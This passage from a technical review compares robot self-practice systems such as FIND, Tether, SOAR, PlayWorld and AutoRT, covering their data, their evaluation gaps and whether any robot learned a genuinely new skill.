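They also did not compare practice with more teleoperation. A person steering the robot and recording demonstrations as fast as FIND completed its 456 episodes would more than double the original 400 in six hours, and training the VLA on all of them might have done as well. That would have taken six hours of steering, though, while FIND needed 30 rescues.

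### Tether's recordings against human demonstrations

In Tether, Liang and colleagues compared recordings made in play with the same number of human demonstrations. They trained a separate Diffusion Policy for each of the six tasks after every 500 attempts, using all the successes so far. The policies kept improving, and most ended close to perfect. Policies trained on 141 to 202 human demonstrations per task did about as well, though slightly worse on average.

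Liang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the slight advantage. Play scatters the objects more randomly than a person tidying the scene does. Tether also adapts its movements from a few demonstrations, so its recordings are more alike and easier to imitate than hundreds of demonstrations in which a person moves differently each time.

The comparison holds the number of recordings fixed, but not the robot's time. Tether produced a success every 86 seconds. If a person needed a minute per demonstration, including rearranging the objects, the same 1,085 recordings would take 18 hours instead of 26. So Tether may not use the robot more efficiently than a person would, but it saves human labour, since people recorded only ten demonstrations per task.

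The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. A Diffusion Policy trained on ten demonstrations succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts at four similar tasks, and the policy trained after play did much better. But Tether, the method that collected the play data, had already succeeded in 39 of 40. Play turned Tether's ability into a policy that can react to what the camera shows while the arm moves, which Tether's own movements cannot do.

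Liang and colleagues also sampled 20 scenes per task from play, with tilted bowls and tangled objects, and used them to test the policies trained on human demonstrations. Tether, with its ten demonstrations, did better on every task. So more human demonstrations from tidy scenes would not have been enough to keep unattended practice going.

### Practising inside PlayWorld's video model

PlayWorld uses its practice data indirectly. Yin and colleagues trained a video world model on 30 hours of play to predict the results of a robot's actions, and then let a policy practise inside that model.

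Yin and colleagues started from a diffusion policy trained on fewer than ten demonstrations. Such a policy produces a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step. They left the policy unchanged and trained a small network by reinforcement learning to choose better starting numbers. The reward was the change in task progress, as estimated by a model trained on a few demonstrations.

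On the real robot, Yin and colleagues report an improvement in success of "up to 65%" on two example tasks. The figure is hard to interpret because in one place they measure it against the policy before this training, and in another against a policy trained inside a different video model that had learned from human demonstrations. "Up to" also means that the figure describes only the task that improved more.

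The video model trained on demonstrations often predicted success when the gripper had missed. Reinforcement learning exploited these errors, which lowered the success rate on the real robot. PlayWorld's video model was trained on data that included many missed grasps and slips.

Yin and colleagues also trained video models on six hours each of human demonstrations, human play (people moving objects freely by teleoperation) and robot play. They compared the predicted video with reality using LPIPS, an error measure that estimates how different two images look. Averaged over the six kinds of interaction they tested, the error was 0.090 for demonstrations, 0.086 for human play and 0.079 for robot play. Increasing robot play to 30 hours lowered the error only to 0.075, a smaller improvement than switching from demonstrations or human play to the same amount of robot play.

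Both the test clips and the robot play came from robot policies, however, so the comparison somewhat favours robot play. It also measures video quality, not success at a task.

### Whether gains shrink as the proposer gets more freedom

The systems differ widely in how much the model could decide. The table shows this alongside the amount of practice per task and the result. It includes RATS, which Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation.

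| System | Where practice tasks came from | Practice per task | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | A list of 8 | About 57 attempts in six hours | 55% to 71.9% |
| Tether | A list of 6 | About 181 successes | 1 of 40 to near-perfect on most tasks |
| SOAR | A list of 36 across ten scenes | About 130 episodes judged successful | 28% to 57% |
| PlayWorld | Invented by a VLM | Not counted by task | Up to 65%, on two tasks |
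| AutoRT | Invented by a language model, mostly "pick" and an object | About 3 successes per instruction | 1 of 34 to 6 of 34 |
| RATS (simulation) | Invented by a language model | 50 rounds in all | 23.2% to 32.3% |

Across AutoRT and the three systems with task lists, the results fit the idea that robots improve less when the model has more freedom to choose tasks. AutoRT invented the most tasks and has the weakest result. It recorded only about three successes per instruction, and the spoon scene in SOAR suggests that even 200 episodes may be too few.

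AutoRT's gain could have been small because it faced the hardest test or because it used an older model. Ahn and colleagues chose to test abilities that RT-1 lacked, whereas SOAR, FIND and Tether tested the tasks their robots had practised.

PlayWorld is only an apparent counterexample. Its VLM invented tasks freely and its reported gain is large, but the invented tasks supplied data just for the video model. People chose the two tasks on which the policy then improved and supplied demonstrations of them. This approach may avoid the drawback of free invention, because a video model can learn from any contact between gripper and object. The invented tasks need not repeat, and the policy can concentrate on a few tasks afterwards.

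AutoRT's teleoperated data allow a rough comparison within one system, because the open prompt used for teleoperation produced the most inventive tasks. Training on those data alone gave 0 successes in 24 trials on one test and 2 in 10 on another, no better than training on all the data. But the teleoperated set was far smaller than the full set, and two or three successes are too few to support a conclusion. A proper test would give one robot the same hours of practice with a short task list, a long task list and no list, then compare the three resulting versions on the same tasks.

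### Testing in the scenes where the robots practised

Most of these gains were measured in places where the robot had practised. SOAR's results come from the same ten scenes as its data. Three of its five tabletops and 14 of its 19 objects were new to the starting policy, so some of the rise from 28% to 57% is probably the policy getting used to them. That is useful if the robot will stay at the same table, but it does not show that the improvement would carry over to another room.

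The test of the policy trained on all ten scenes did not measure how well the improvement transfers to new scenes, because the three test scenes were among those ten. Training on nine scenes and testing on the tenth would have measured this without collecting more data.

FIND tested the robot at the table where it had practised, with the same cubes and mug. Tether's policies coped with randomly placed objects, but the furniture stayed the same. The policies tuned in PlayWorld handled starting positions they had not met during tuning, a somewhat harder test. PlayWorld's experiments with unfamiliar objects measured only the video model's predictions.

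AutoRT's robots practised in four buildings, so they had the best chance of learning something that carries over, but 34 attempts per model are too few to tell whether they did.

### The missing comparison

None of these results shows how much of the improvement came from letting a model choose the tasks. SOAR, FIND and Tether are good evidence that robots can improve through largely unattended practice on tasks people have chosen. To measure the effect of the model's choices, a study would have to include a comparison group with the same robot time on random tasks or on a schedule set by a person.

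Each study holds something different constant. Tether matches the number of successful recordings, while SOAR's main comparisons change the learning method and keep the data the same. PlayWorld matches hours of data, but its robot-play data differ from the human data in both who chose the tasks and who moved the arm. On real hardware, FIND comes closest to isolating the effect of task choice by testing a version without the preference for weak tasks, but that version still practised tasks people had listed. RATS included a comparison with random tasks, but only in simulation.

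The missing experiment would be affordable. Suppose a team with a table like FIND's compared four groups:

- a model invents the tasks
- a model chooses from a human list, favouring weak tasks
- a program picks feasible tasks from the same list at random
- a person steers the robot through the list

With five six-hour runs per group, practice would take 120 robot-hours, the same as SOAR's. Testing each run with 160 attempts, at FIND's pace, would add about 42 hours. The test would need to include some tasks that are on none of the lists, because testing only listed tasks would favour the groups that practised them.

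At the final checkpoint, the success rates in FIND's five runs, as scored by its VLM, had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. With that much variation, a comparison of two groups of five runs would reliably detect a difference of about nine points but often miss a difference of three.

### Whether any robot learned a skill it lacked

None of the five hardware studies clearly shows a robot learning a new skill through its own practice, if a new skill means a task that the starting policy always fails and that nobody has demonstrated to it.

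FIND and Tether practised tasks that people had already demonstrated. SOAR's policy began with a success rate of 20% to 40% on each of the six tasks, and the SOAR paper leaves learning new skills to future work.

Three results come nearer:

- AutoRT's retrained RT-1 picked up objects at heights where the original had failed 24 times out of 24. But a scripted program that people had written could already pick things up, and the model learned from its recordings. A policy with a true success rate of 10% would also fail 24 times in a row about 8% of the time.
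- SOAR's language policy went from 0% on all six tasks to 32% on average when trained on each scene's own data. The practice probably taught it mainly the names of unfamiliar objects, though, and the recordings came from the goal-image policy, which could already do the tasks.
- The policy tuned in PlayWorld recovered from trouble with movements such as scooping, which went beyond its demonstrations. Because the diffusion policy itself stayed fixed, the training brought out movements it could already generate and used them in new situations.

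RATS adds skills in a more literal sense, as new programs, but it builds them from functions that people supplied, and only in simulation.

The number of attempts needed to collect successes explains much of this. Imitation learning from a robot's own attempts needs successful ones to copy. A policy that succeeds in 28% of attempts, SOAR's starting average, produces 100 successes in about 360 attempts, which would take under five hours at Tether's pace of one attempt every 48 seconds. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 10,000 attempts, or 133 hours. FIND's reinforcement learning also depends on successes, because its only reward is a 1 for success. At a 1% success rate, a robot that attempted a task 57 times in six hours would more likely than not fail every time.

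When a model proposes a task the policy can't yet do, the first successes therefore have to come from another source. In AutoRT, people supplied them by steering the robot through the most inventive proposals. This may be how wiping entered its data. Wiping improved from 1 success in 10 attempts to 2 with the teleoperated recordings and 3 with all the data, but ten attempts per model are far too few to show that the robot had learned to wipe.
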